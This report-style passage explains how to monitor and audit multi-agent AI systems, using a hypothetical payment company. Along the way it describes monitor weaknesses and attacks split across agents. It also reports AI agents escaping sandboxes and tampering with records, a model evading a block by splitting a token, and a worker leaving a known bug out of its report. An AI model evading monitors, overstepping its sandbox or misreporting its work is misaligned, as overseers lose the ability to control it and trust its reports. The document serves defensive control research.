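A monitor can prevent harm if it checks messages before they are delivered, but checking afterwards can only shorten the harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, lists systems that examine activity after the fact under asynchronous monitoring. It lists sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers that can stop an action under blocking interventions.

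The payment company can use both methods. Messages to the bank-connection worker could wait for a score, because a payment may be impossible to recover. The rest could go through at once, since a mistake like a wrong column heading is easy to fix. This also shortens the queue. In the earlier example of eight workers and a slow monitor, the average delay falls from 10 seconds to 2.5 seconds if only a quarter of the messages have to wait and a second copy of the monitor reads the others afterwards.

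When a score passes the threshold, the mildest response is to hold the message until a stronger monitor or a person reviews it. Blocking the message is quicker, but it reveals to the sender that something stopped it. The model that split its token did so after a block, so a company that blocks messages should also look closely at what the sender does next. Pausing the whole session prevents a second attempt but also interrupts all the harmless work in progress. In OpenAI's system for long-running models, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has kept adjusting it to interrupt less.

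For the most serious alerts in its research systems, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing when in doubt is the safer default, but it depends on people carrying it out.

### Stopping a run within 35 seconds

In September 2026 this arrangement failed at its last step. An OpenAI research model in training used DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites, to reach the internet from a sandbox that was supposed to be isolated. Diario TI reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone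 shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours later.

In November OpenAI introduced a central service called Control Room to close this gap. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the mechanism:

1. A researcher's job asks Control Room for a unique ID when it starts.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
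4. If a monitoring system or a person has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the job gets no more output.

If Control Room breaks down, the engine refuses every request, a design called fail-closed. OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research jobs run on many different programs that change often, while nearly all model output comes through a few uniform paths. The same reasoning supports complete mediation. Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after an order to stop because the system uses a cache instead of making a fresh check for every request. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of shortcut. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

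An agent that takes one action every 10 seconds can take three or four more actions in 35 seconds, about 180 in the half hour that staff have to assess an alert, and 900 in 2.5 hours. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, the 35 seconds start only when the stop order arrives, so slow detection or a hesitant reviewer can still account for most of the delay. The job's ordinary software may also keep running after the model stops. If an agent has already started a program that deletes files, stopping the agent does not necessarily stop the deletion.

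This design suggests that the hub is the wrong place for the payment company's stop switch. The hub can refuse to deliver a worker's messages, but the worker can still call its model and use its tools. If the company also sent all its agents' model requests through its own gateway, it could stop one worker completely and leave the other seven running.

### What the laboratories' experience shows

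In July 2026, OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour during the cybersecurity evaluations in which its agents escaped their sandbox and then broke into Hugging Face. When OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape. In the original run, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point.

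That is encouraging, but the replay is a weak test of how the system would handle something new, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to this incident. The September escape is better evidence, since the monitors caught a live case in 15 minutes. Replays of the long-running model's earlier misconduct were mixed. OpenAI found that its new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if it hadn't timed out first.

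The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitoring now covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal Codex traffic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring as one of several layers of protection, so that a failure in one need not lead to harm. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two safety organisations found gaps in the system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has patched them, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

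Anthropic relies more on checking afterwards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended this offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Coverage had been incomplete. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic sampled only 0.2% of the activity in one setting. In another case, agents started by other agents deleted jobs while unmonitored, and Anthropic found out from the damage. The commentary also mentions a classifier for chemical and biological risks that had a gap Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. A monitor that has stopped working produces no alerts, just like a working monitor that has found no problems. The payment company could tell the two apart by sending a planted harmful message through the hub every hour and checking that an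 alert comes back.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's report on misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

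If the main reason for reassurance is that models have limited ability, that reassurance will weaken as models improve unless monitoring improves too. The laboratories' results are also hard to apply to a monitor at a hub. OpenAI's reviewers see tool calls, network records and the agents' chains of thought, none of which normally pass through the payment company's hub. A monitor that reads only assignments and final reports would probably have caught less.

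### What makes a monitor trusted

Developers may trust a monitor for either of two reasons. Its training and its behavior in tests may give them evidence that it will not try to work against them. Or they may have evidence that it would fail if it tried, because it is bad at planning in secret or hiding what it is doing. This second kind of evidence is easier to get for a weak model, which is why trusted monitors tend to be older or smaller than the agents they monitor.

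Neither kind of evidence makes the monitor good at its job. A weak model may be honest and still miss a flaw that a more capable worker has hidden in the refund code, or believe an explanation that a stronger model would recognize as false. The monitor's honesty matters less as the gap in ability between it and the worker grows.

Suppose a weak, trusted monitor catches 60% of harmful messages, and a monitor as capable as the workers catches 90% when it is honest. If the stronger monitor is honest with probability q and catches nothing otherwise, its expected detection rate is 0.9q, so it is the better choice when q is above two thirds.

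Estimating q is difficult. The company needs the probability that the monitor is honest when the workers are deliberately doing harm, which may be much lower than on an ordinary day, especially if the monitor and the workers are built on the same model. When a worker makes an honest mistake or an outsider has tricked it, the monitor's loyalty matters less and the stronger model has a clearer advantage.

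The company could run both monitors and raise an alert when either one flags a message. Detection would then stay at 60% or better even if the strong monitor were dishonest, but the number of false alarms could be as high as the two monitors' combined total. If each has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the company could face up to 200 false alerts a day, which would take about 17 hours to review. To save time, it might let the strong monitor dismiss some of the weak one's alerts, but a dishonest monitor could then dismiss the correct ones.

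## Detecting harm that is spread across several agents

A more capable monitor does not help if the message it reads contains nothing suspicious. Suppose someone is using the payment company's workers to steal card numbers. One worker asks which table holds the numbers, a second exports some customer records to test its code, and a third asks for access to an outside server. Ordinary software projects involve all three. The strongest argument for having a hub is that a monitor there can see these actions together, while a monitor confined to one worker cannot.

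### Adding up weak evidence

Bayes' rule shows how quickly weak evidence accumulates. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. New evidence multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose that one task in 10,000 serves a harmful plan, and that each message is three times as likely under a harmful plan as under ordinary work. The odds that a task serves a harmful plan start at 1 to 9,999, and after k messages they are 3^k to 9,999.

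| Messages | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 243 | 2.4% |
| 9 | 19,683 | 66% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 86% |

If each flagged task had a 0.03% probability of being harmful, staff would have to examine more than 3,000 tasks to find a harmful one. At 86%, about six in seven alerts would be correct. If the ten messages came from five workers, two from each, a monitor that judged each worker separately would never estimate a probability above 0.09%.

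The multiplication is valid only if the messages are independent given whether the plan is harmful. This means that among harmful plans, and separately among harmless ones, seeing one message doesn't change how likely the next one is. If the orchestrator pastes the same odd sentence into ten prompts, the ten copies count as only one piece of evidence. The probability that the plan is harmful is still 0.03%, but a monitor that multiplies ten times will compute 86%.

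A shared innocent explanation causes a similar error. Suppose one task in 1,000 is an authorised security test, which produces these messages as often as a harmful plan does. After ten messages, the probability of harm is only about 9%. More messages of the same kind cannot raise it above one in eleven (9.1%), because they are equally likely under both explanations.

Dependence can also make the computed figure too low. Reading card numbers and opening a connection to an outside server may each be routine, but doing one right after the other may be rare unless somebody is stealing the numbers. The monitor has to judge the two messages together to notice this.

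### What separate monitors miss

In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) prove a limit for any monitor, however capable, that sees only one piece of a plan. Its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between harmful and harmless pieces. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of messages, between the probability that a harmful piece falls in the set and the probability that a harmless piece does. If the distance is 0.02, a monitor that flags 1% of harmless pieces can flag at most 3% of harmful ones.

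A monitor that sees the pieces together avoids this limit but can still fail. In one of Hu and Wang's tests, the pieces formed a harmful program once an agent joined them. A monitor that saw every piece blocked none of 50 attacks because it could not recover the program from the pieces, whereas a monitor that knew how the attack had encoded the program blocked all 50. A company would rarely know this in practice, so the second result is an upper bound on what monitoring could achieve.

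Experiments with teams of agents also show the weakness of monitoring each agent separately. *Multi-Agent AI Control* (Makins, Angelini and colleagues) found that monitors that read each agent separately became less likely to catch any of them as more agents coordinated an attack. In *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* (Kitaoka, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a monitor flagged 3% of successful team attacks when it read the agents separately and 41% when it read them together, compared with 82% when a single agent did the whole job. The joint reading assumed that the monitor already knew which agents belonged together. In August 2026, Anderson wrote that every current monitoring protocol he knew of read agents individually.

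### What the monitor has to remember and group

To combine evidence, the monitor needs state, which is information it stores between messages and keeps when a worker finishes or a new session starts. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* addresses the simpler case of subtasks that arrive within a single conversation, and proposes an external monitor that follows the whole conversation. The paper includes a dataset of 4,634 tasks for studying decomposition attacks. A monitor at the hub would have to follow eight conversations at once. It could also combine measurements from inside several agents' models, which a later section covers.

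The monitor has to group related messages before it judges them. Suppose that 30% of messages under a harmful plan mention customer data and 10% of harmless messages do, which gives the likelihood ratio of 3 used above. Among 100,000 harmless messages, about 10,000 will mention customer data. If the monitor took any ten of these, related or not, and multiplied their likelihood ratios, it would calculate an 86% chance of a harmful plan even though all ten messages are harmless.

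The grouping therefore has to be based on something other than suspicion, such as a common task, file or subject. The calculation also has to include messages in the group that do not mention customer data, each of which multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

Within a single task, the hub makes it easy to group messages, because the router assigned all eight workers to the refund change. Grouping is harder if a plan runs through several tasks on different days, because the monitor has to infer the connection from what the messages have in common.

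The monitor also needs the engineer's request and all eight of the orchestrator's prompts. If the monitor checks the accounting worker's export of customer records only against the prompt that ordered it, the export looks reasonable. The monitor must compare the prompts with the original request to flag that three workers are handling stored card numbers for a change of currency.

### Too many combinations to check

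A company might hope to avoid grouping by testing every combination of messages, but there are far too many. With 100,000 messages a day, the numbers are:

| Messages in each combination | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 billion |
| 3 | 167 trillion |
| 10 | About 3 × 10^43 |

At a million checks a second, the pairs would take about 83 minutes and the triples more than five years. False alarms would be a problem even for the pairs. A check that wrongly flagged one harmless pair in a million would raise 5,000 false alarms a day.

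A model with a large context window could instead read the whole log and look for connections. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this with 26 attacks spread over many sessions and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which resembled attacks. In separate tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read one session at a time, the full log, or a memory of 50 entries selected by a ranking program. The table gives the results for the harder version of the attacks, in which individual sessions looked more ordinary.

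| What the model read | Attacks caught (of 26) | False alarms, plainly harmless (of 14) | False alarms, harmless but suspicious-looking (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The full log | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| The 50-entry memory | 19 | 0 | 3 |

Reading the full log was no better than reading sessions separately. Harmless messages diluted the evidence. Lack of space did not cause the missed attacks, since the logs filled at most 15% of the model's context window. The model caught six attacks from a single session that it missed in the full log, and five others only from the full log. Running both methods would have caught 19 attacks, as many as with the memory, but with at least three times as many false alarms on the suspicious-looking scenarios.

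The test is small, covers one family of models and comes from a security company, Intrinsec AI. The model also received different instructions with the 50-entry memory, so the selection may not account for all of the improvement.

### A monitor that joins evidence from many accounts

A larger study tested a monitor that groups messages as they arrive. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed it for a company that supplies a model to many users, where an attacker can divide the work among several accounts. The monitor handles each new request in five steps:

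1. An ordinary monitor reads the request in its own conversation and gives it a suspicion score.
2. Another model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
3. The software compares the embedding with the average of each existing cluster of conversations. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
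4. The cluster stores its suspicious entries in order of score and drops exact duplicates.
5. If the request has a high score, or the highest scores in the cluster add up to enough, a second model reads the request together with the most suspicious related entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

Dropping duplicates prevents the same evidence from being counted more than once, but only when the copies are identical. Clustering reduces computation because the method compares each new request only with the cluster averages. Regrouping all past conversations for each request would take work that grows with the square of their number. The second model runs so rarely that about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

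Brown and colleagues created the attacks by having one model divide hacking exercises among several GPT-5.2 workers. The monitor saw only the workers' conversations, mixed into 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones from coding and web agents. The baseline was an ordinary monitor that used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, but read one conversation at a time. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and the false-alarm rate was the share of harmless conversations in which it refused something.

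| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Baseline | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Baseline | 55% | 1.47% |

Combining evidence gave a clear but moderate improvement. To catch 85% of attacks in the larger stream, the monitor with memory interrupted 4.30% of harmless conversations, while the baseline interrupted 9.01%. Over 27,200 harmless conversations, that is about 1,170 interruptions instead of 2,450. The monitor with memory also caught attacks about 30% earlier, measured in the attacker's steps, which matters if the last steps do the most damage.

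In real traffic, probably far fewer than one in a hundred conversations are harmful, and Brown and colleagues warn that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The models are also old. A current model would probably be a better monitor, but current workers might leave less evidence.

Six people attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters and that ambiguous old entries caused false alarms. The final version therefore examines several clusters at once and forwards only the most suspicious entries. It also caught many jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, because the testers reused variants of the same attempt in different sessions. Brown and colleagues do not consider the problem solved, since a determined attacker can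 still hide evidence.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The espionage campaign that Anderson describes shows that attackers already divide work in this way. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude acted as an orchestrator, giving technical tasks to other Claude agents that had no information about the wider purpose. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

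Anthropic detected the campaign from its sustained activity in mid-September 2025. The company then took ten days to map the campaign's full extent, banning accounts as it found them. This method of attack has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports it among every class of actor that the company investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, from state services to lone individuals.

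The case is good evidence that judging tasks one by one can miss a harmful plan. It is weaker evidence for placing a monitor at the hub, because the attackers ran the hub. Anthropic could connect the agents' tasks because it supplied the model, so every agent's requests reached its servers. The gateway for model requests suggested earlier would give the payment company a similar view of its own agents.

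### When one hub sees only part of the plan

A plan can extend beyond one organisation, so a single hub's monitor may see only part of it. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the group's use of Claude. If five of the ten messages in the Bayes example passed through the payment company's hub and the other five through its bank's, each hub's monitor would calculate a probability of 2.4%, whereas a monitor with all ten would calculate 86%.

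How much this matters depends on the target. An agent has to reach the company's data to steal its card numbers, so the company has a fair chance of seeing the steps closest to the harm. If the attackers use the company's worker agents only for a small part of an attack on someone else, almost none of the attack may be visible at the hub.

Organisations can recover some of the missing evidence by sharing what each of them has seen. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers to train their own models. A typical prompt looked harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and could confirm who they were. Anthropic now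 shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities.

The payment company and its bank might not need to share the messages themselves. If both used the same reference number for a disputed refund, each could share only the combined likelihood ratio of its own messages, which is 243 for each in the example. Multiplying the two ratios gives 59,049, which corresponds to a probability of 86%. This works only if the two sets of messages are independent and both monitors estimate their ratios well. It would also miss a pair of messages that look suspicious only when read together.

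## Keeping logs and auditing them afterwards

Some faults get past every monitor. If no message about the refund change looked suspicious at the time, the company has to use its records to find out why the refunds are a few cents short.

### What a log entry holds

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs of agent systems with unusually complete logs. For each step, they kept the agent's name, everything it received as input, its output and the details of any tool call. For the whole run, they kept the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's code. The payment company would want similar fields:

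| Field | What an auditor learns from it |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | Which event came first |
| Sender and recipient | Who wrote the message and who received it |
| Full text | The exact wording, including anything a later summary left out |
| Model version and standing instructions | Whether the agent changed between two runs |
| Task identifier | Which entries belong to the refund change |
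| Parent entry | Which earlier entry led to this one |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent asked a tool to do and what came back |

The task identifier and the parent entry turn the log into a trace. An auditor can search for the identifier to find every entry about the refund change, and follow the parent numbers from any of these entries back to the engineer's request.

Here is a short piece of that trace:

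| Entry | Parent | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 12 | Orchestrator | Exchange-rate worker | Asks for a function that returns the euro rate for a given day |
| 42 | 41 | Exchange-rate worker | Rate service (a tool) | Requests the rate for 3 March; the result is 0.9237 euros per dollar |
| 43 | 42 | Exchange-rate worker | Orchestrator | Reports that the function works and returns 0.92 for 3 March |
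| 44 | 43 | Orchestrator | Refund-calculation worker | Asks it to multiply refunds by the function's rate |
| 45 | 44 | Refund-calculation worker | Orchestrator | Reports that a $20 refund comes to €18.40 and that all tests pass |

The customer should have received €18.47. The wrong amount appears in entry 45, but the refund-calculation worker multiplied correctly. The auditor follows the parent numbers back and finds the rate of 0.92 in entry 43 and the true rate in entry 42. The exchange-rate worker had rounded the rate to two decimal places, as if it were an amount of money.

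Real failures can also surface several steps after the mistake that caused them. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. A second agent compared two rankings at step 16 and overlooked a film, but the wrong count appeared only at step 19.

### What a hub adds and what it loses

If every worker kept its own log, a difference of a few seconds between two machines' clocks could put entry 44 before entry 43 when the logs were combined. A hub stamps all messages with one clock, numbers them in order of arrival and stores them in one format. But the order doesn't show which message led to which. With eight workers active, the entry just before 44 could easily be an unrelated report from the database worker, so each entry still needs a parent number, the number of the message that prompted it.

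The hub's own log would contain only entries 41, 43, 44 and 45, because entry 42 records work that the exchange-rate worker did between messages. Without entry 42, the auditor could not tell whether the worker had rounded the rate or the rate service had supplied 0.92.

An incomplete log can also mislead an auditor about what an agent knew. An auditor who has only the original messages may assume that the agent could still read an instruction that the harness had cut or summarised to free up room in the context window. If the log holds only the summary, the auditor can't recover the original wording. The company therefore needs to keep the originals, the summaries and a record of what the model received at each call.

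This takes little space if the log stores each message once and lists, for each call, the numbers of the entries in the context window. In the earlier example of a 200-message session, storing the model's full input at every call would take about 100 times as much space as storing each message once.

Chen and colleagues measured how much agents' inputs help in tracing failures. With complete logs, a model identified the right agent in 66% of failures and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs, these figures fell to 56% and 19%. The logs came from software placed between the agents and their models, which recorded every request and response, along with the tool interactions. This required no change to the agents. The gateway for model requests suggested earlier could do the same for the payment company, and its log would be more useful to an auditor than the hub's.

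### Making later changes visible

Someone who wants to hide a mistake might edit the log. Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete old ones. This stops ordinary users, but an administrator may be able to turn the protection off.

Hash chaining makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a slightly different text gives a completely different one, and with a good function it is infeasible to find two texts that share one. The chain works as follows:

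1. The logging program computes the hash of the first entry and stores it.
2. For each later entry, it joins the previous hash to the new entry and hashes the two together. If eₙ is the nth entry and H the hash function, then hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ).
3. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the company's control, such as an external auditor.
4. To check the log, the auditor recomputes the whole chain and compares the result with the hashes received earlier.

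Suppose someone changes 0.92 to 0.9237 in entry 43 to make the refund-calculation worker appear at fault. The hash of entry 43 changes, and so does every later hash, because each one depends on the one before. That person could recompute them all, but the new chain would not match the hash the auditor already holds.

Entries written since the last hourly delivery have no such protection, so someone in control of the log could still rewrite them unnoticed. The chain also cannot restore the original text, so the company needs a second copy.

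An intact chain proves that nobody altered an entry after the auditor received the hash, but not that the entry was true. If a worker reports that all tests pass without having run them, the chain preserves the false report. To check the report, the auditor needs evidence that the worker did not write, such as the test program's own output. A later section covers such records.

The chain also cannot detect events that were never logged. A worker that writes its own log can leave out an embarrassing command, and a worker that has the storage password can add entries in another agent's name. Agents did tamper with records in the Hugging Face incident, which a later section describes. The router and the gateway should therefore write the log, using credentials that no agent holds. The orchestrator is a poor choice because it could edit a report before storing it.

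The router should also store each message before delivering it. If storage fails, the company has to choose between stopping the work and letting agents continue without a record. For messages to the bank-connection worker, stopping is probably the better choice.

### How well audits assign blame

Even a complete and unaltered log takes a long time to audit. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts examined 184 failures from 127 agent systems. The work took about 84 hours, or roughly half an hour per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

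In Who&When, a test by Zhang and colleagues, a model has to name the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. They gave GPT-4o the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly narrow the log down by half. GPT-4o identified the agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once, at 53.5%. It identified the decisive step most accurately when it read one step at a time, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, barely above the roughly 12% expected from random guessing. On logs of more than about 90 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

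Later work has improved on this considerably. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a simple prompt. Other researchers reorganised the log first. DeFA, by Deng and colleagues, maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces how suspected errors spread. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works back through handoffs and repeated details such as numbers, much as the auditor did with the refund. It also tests this method on LongRCA, a collection of much longer logs.

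| Logs | Model and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | GPT-4o, best prompt for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, shorter logs | Claude Opus 5, simple prompt | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, longer logs | Claude Opus 5, simple prompt | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CoLFA | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| LongRCA, 156 steps on average | GLM-5.3-Flash with CoLFA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

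The set-ups differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. The drop on long logs matters more to the payment company, since nine agents working on one change could easily produce several hundred steps. On LongRCA, the success rate was only 36% even when any answer within five steps of the right one counted as a success.

Selecting what the model reads seems to improve accuracy as well as reduce token use. With CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash used 22,000 tokens per log on LongRCA and had a step accuracy of 23.6%. When Luo and colleagues gave it the full text of every step with the same instructions, it used more than twice as many tokens and its step accuracy fell to 19.3%.

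#### Artificial and natural failures

Some much higher figures come from artificial failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the test Who&When Pro was built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. The answer key is reliable because the inserted error is known to have caused the failure. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank log entries. This method found the right step in 90.9% of these failures and in 27.1% of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected.

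The program may have learned to recognise inserted text more than mistakes. It still found 86.8% of the inserted errors after Duan and colleagues masked the content words. On agent software it had not seen in training, its accuracy was 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% achievable by always blaming the last step. The payment company should therefore expect results closer to those on natural failures.

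#### What counts as blame

Part of the difficulty is that reasonable people can blame different agents. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the exchange-rate worker caused the short refunds. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it failed to, because the system could still have recovered. Their rule could shift the blame to the worker that wrote and ran the tests. The company should choose a rule before an audit, particularly if the result decides which worker it replaces.

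A model that reads a finished log is also only estimating what would have happened otherwise. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a causal claim needs an experiment, in which the auditor restores the system to the moment in question, changes only the suspected cause and lets the same agent continue. For the refund, the auditor would restore the state just before entry 44, replace 0.92 with the correct rate in both the code and the report, and check whether the refund comes to €18.47.

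One such run would not be conclusive because, as Yan and colleagues point out, the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next with identical inputs. The auditor would have to repeat the run several times each with and without the correction. The company would also need saved copies of the code and database, and a substitute for the bank so that the test did not pay real refunds. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, rerunning parts of the system raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, so the effort may not be worthwhile for routine failures.

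#### Asking the agents themselves

In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had the agents that did the work investigate the failure. In the version that worked best, each agent reviews the session, writes a report on its own conduct and the others', and then votes in private. This method did better than a single model reading the whole log in all nine combinations of model and test. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the vote identified the agents at fault in 55% of Who&When cases, against 31% for the single model. The figures were 63% and 17% in a simulated rehabilitation clinic, and 85% and 54% in a simulated trading firm.

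The single evaluator tended to attribute failures to agents too late in the sequence. In the clinic, the first agent was a doctor that diagnosed the patient. The doctor was at fault, alone or with others, in 180 trials across three models, and the single evaluator identified the exact set of agents at fault in three of those trials.

Discussion made the agents worse at this task. When they read one another's reports before voting, accuracy in the trading firm fell by 49 percentage points for two of the three models. The trading data contained a harmless oddity that most reports mentioned, and agents added the analyst responsible for that data to their lists of suspects. A hub is well suited to voting without discussion, because it can collect the votes without showing them to the other agents.

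The comparison somewhat favours the vote, because the counting procedure always named the true number of culprits, whereas the single model could report that nothing was wrong. The vote also used 5 to 23 times as many tokens in the two simulations. A larger worry for safety is that these agents had no reason to protect themselves or each other. An agent that had sabotaged the refund code could vote for someone else, and the others might do the same if all eight workers ran on the same model.

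The other studies share this limitation, because their logs mostly contain honest mistakes or inserted errors. An agent that expected an audit could leave misleading evidence, so audits may well be less accurate when the sabotage is deliberate.

For now, automated audits are more useful for deciding where a person should look first than for settling what caused a failure. They are also more reliable across many failures than on a single one. All three of Zhang and colleagues' original methods did poorly on individual cases but correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one hand-built system. If half of the payment company's audits identified the exchange-rate worker as the cause, its instructions would be worth checking even if several of those audits were wrong.

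### Helping people search the log

People who debug centralised systems complain that the logs are hard to use. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight practitioners, who described long, unstructured logs in which related actions were far apart. One practitioner had to work out by hand whether the agents had carried out their plans, because the logs did not record it. Sheng and colleagues then built a tool that summarises a run at three levels, from the overall plan down to single operations. In a test, 12 developers found more errors with the tool than with a plain display of the log. The developers interviewed by Yan and colleagues also wanted summaries, but insisted on access to the raw entries behind them.

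Fixed rules could narrow the search further. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes attaching contracts, which are conditions that a program can check, to a trace. The payment company might require a successful test run between the last code change and the merge. The program would report the first entry that broke the rule, without a model having to interpret the log. Other contracts could detect a team that is repeating work without making progress, for example when the number of unfinished subtasks, pending approvals and retries has stopped falling.

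The framework also introduces deliberate faults, such as a failing outside service, to test whether the system contains the damage. Paduraru and colleagues define the method and the measurements but report no full experimental study, so it is unclear how many real failures such contracts would catch. A contract would have missed the rounded exchange rate unless somebody had written a rule about decimal places.

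### Privacy and legal duties

A log that is complete enough for an audit is also a valuable target for attackers. The payment company's log would contain customer records, code and perhaps passwords that appeared in tool results. An attacker who would otherwise have to break into eight separate sandboxes could get all of it from one place. The company can reduce the risk by letting the router write to the log but not read it, and by letting auditors open only the logs of tasks they are investigating.

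A log can also hold identifiers, hashes and redacted inputs instead of the full content, as Paduraru and colleagues suggest. This protects customers, but it conflicts with the finding that auditors need complete inputs. Nobody could have found the rounding error if the numbers in entries 42 and 43 had been redacted.

Hashes also hide less than they seem to. Suppose the log shows the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card number, along with a hash of the whole number. The six unknown digits allow a million combinations, and the check formula described earlier rules out nine in ten. An attacker could hash the remaining 100,000 candidates almost instantly and see which one matches. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this, as long as the company stores the key separately from the log.

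Deleting personal data raises another problem, because removing an entry breaks the hash chain. The company can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its keyed hash in the chain. It can then delete a customer's data and still show that the other entries are intact.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires logging and traceability (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14) for high-risk AI systems in fields such as healthcare. A hospital that used an orchestrator and workers in such a system would have to design its log to meet these requirements and protect patients' privacy.

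## What workers think but do not report

Even a complete log of the orchestrator's traffic would hold only a small part of what the workers did. Suppose the refund-calculation worker processes 200,000 tokens, counting the files it reads, its chain of thought, its tool calls and their results, and then sends the orchestrator a 1,000-token report. The report is 0.5% as long as the text the worker processed, and the worker chooses what to include in it.

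Most of what the worker left out of its report was code that nobody needed to see again. But the worker had also noticed that refunds would be wrong for orders paid partly with a gift card. It wrote in its chain of thought that such orders were rare, returned to the main task and reported, "Added euro refunds, all tests pass." Both claims were true, so the monitor flagged nothing and the orchestrator merged the code.

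### Why a better monitor cannot recover the omission

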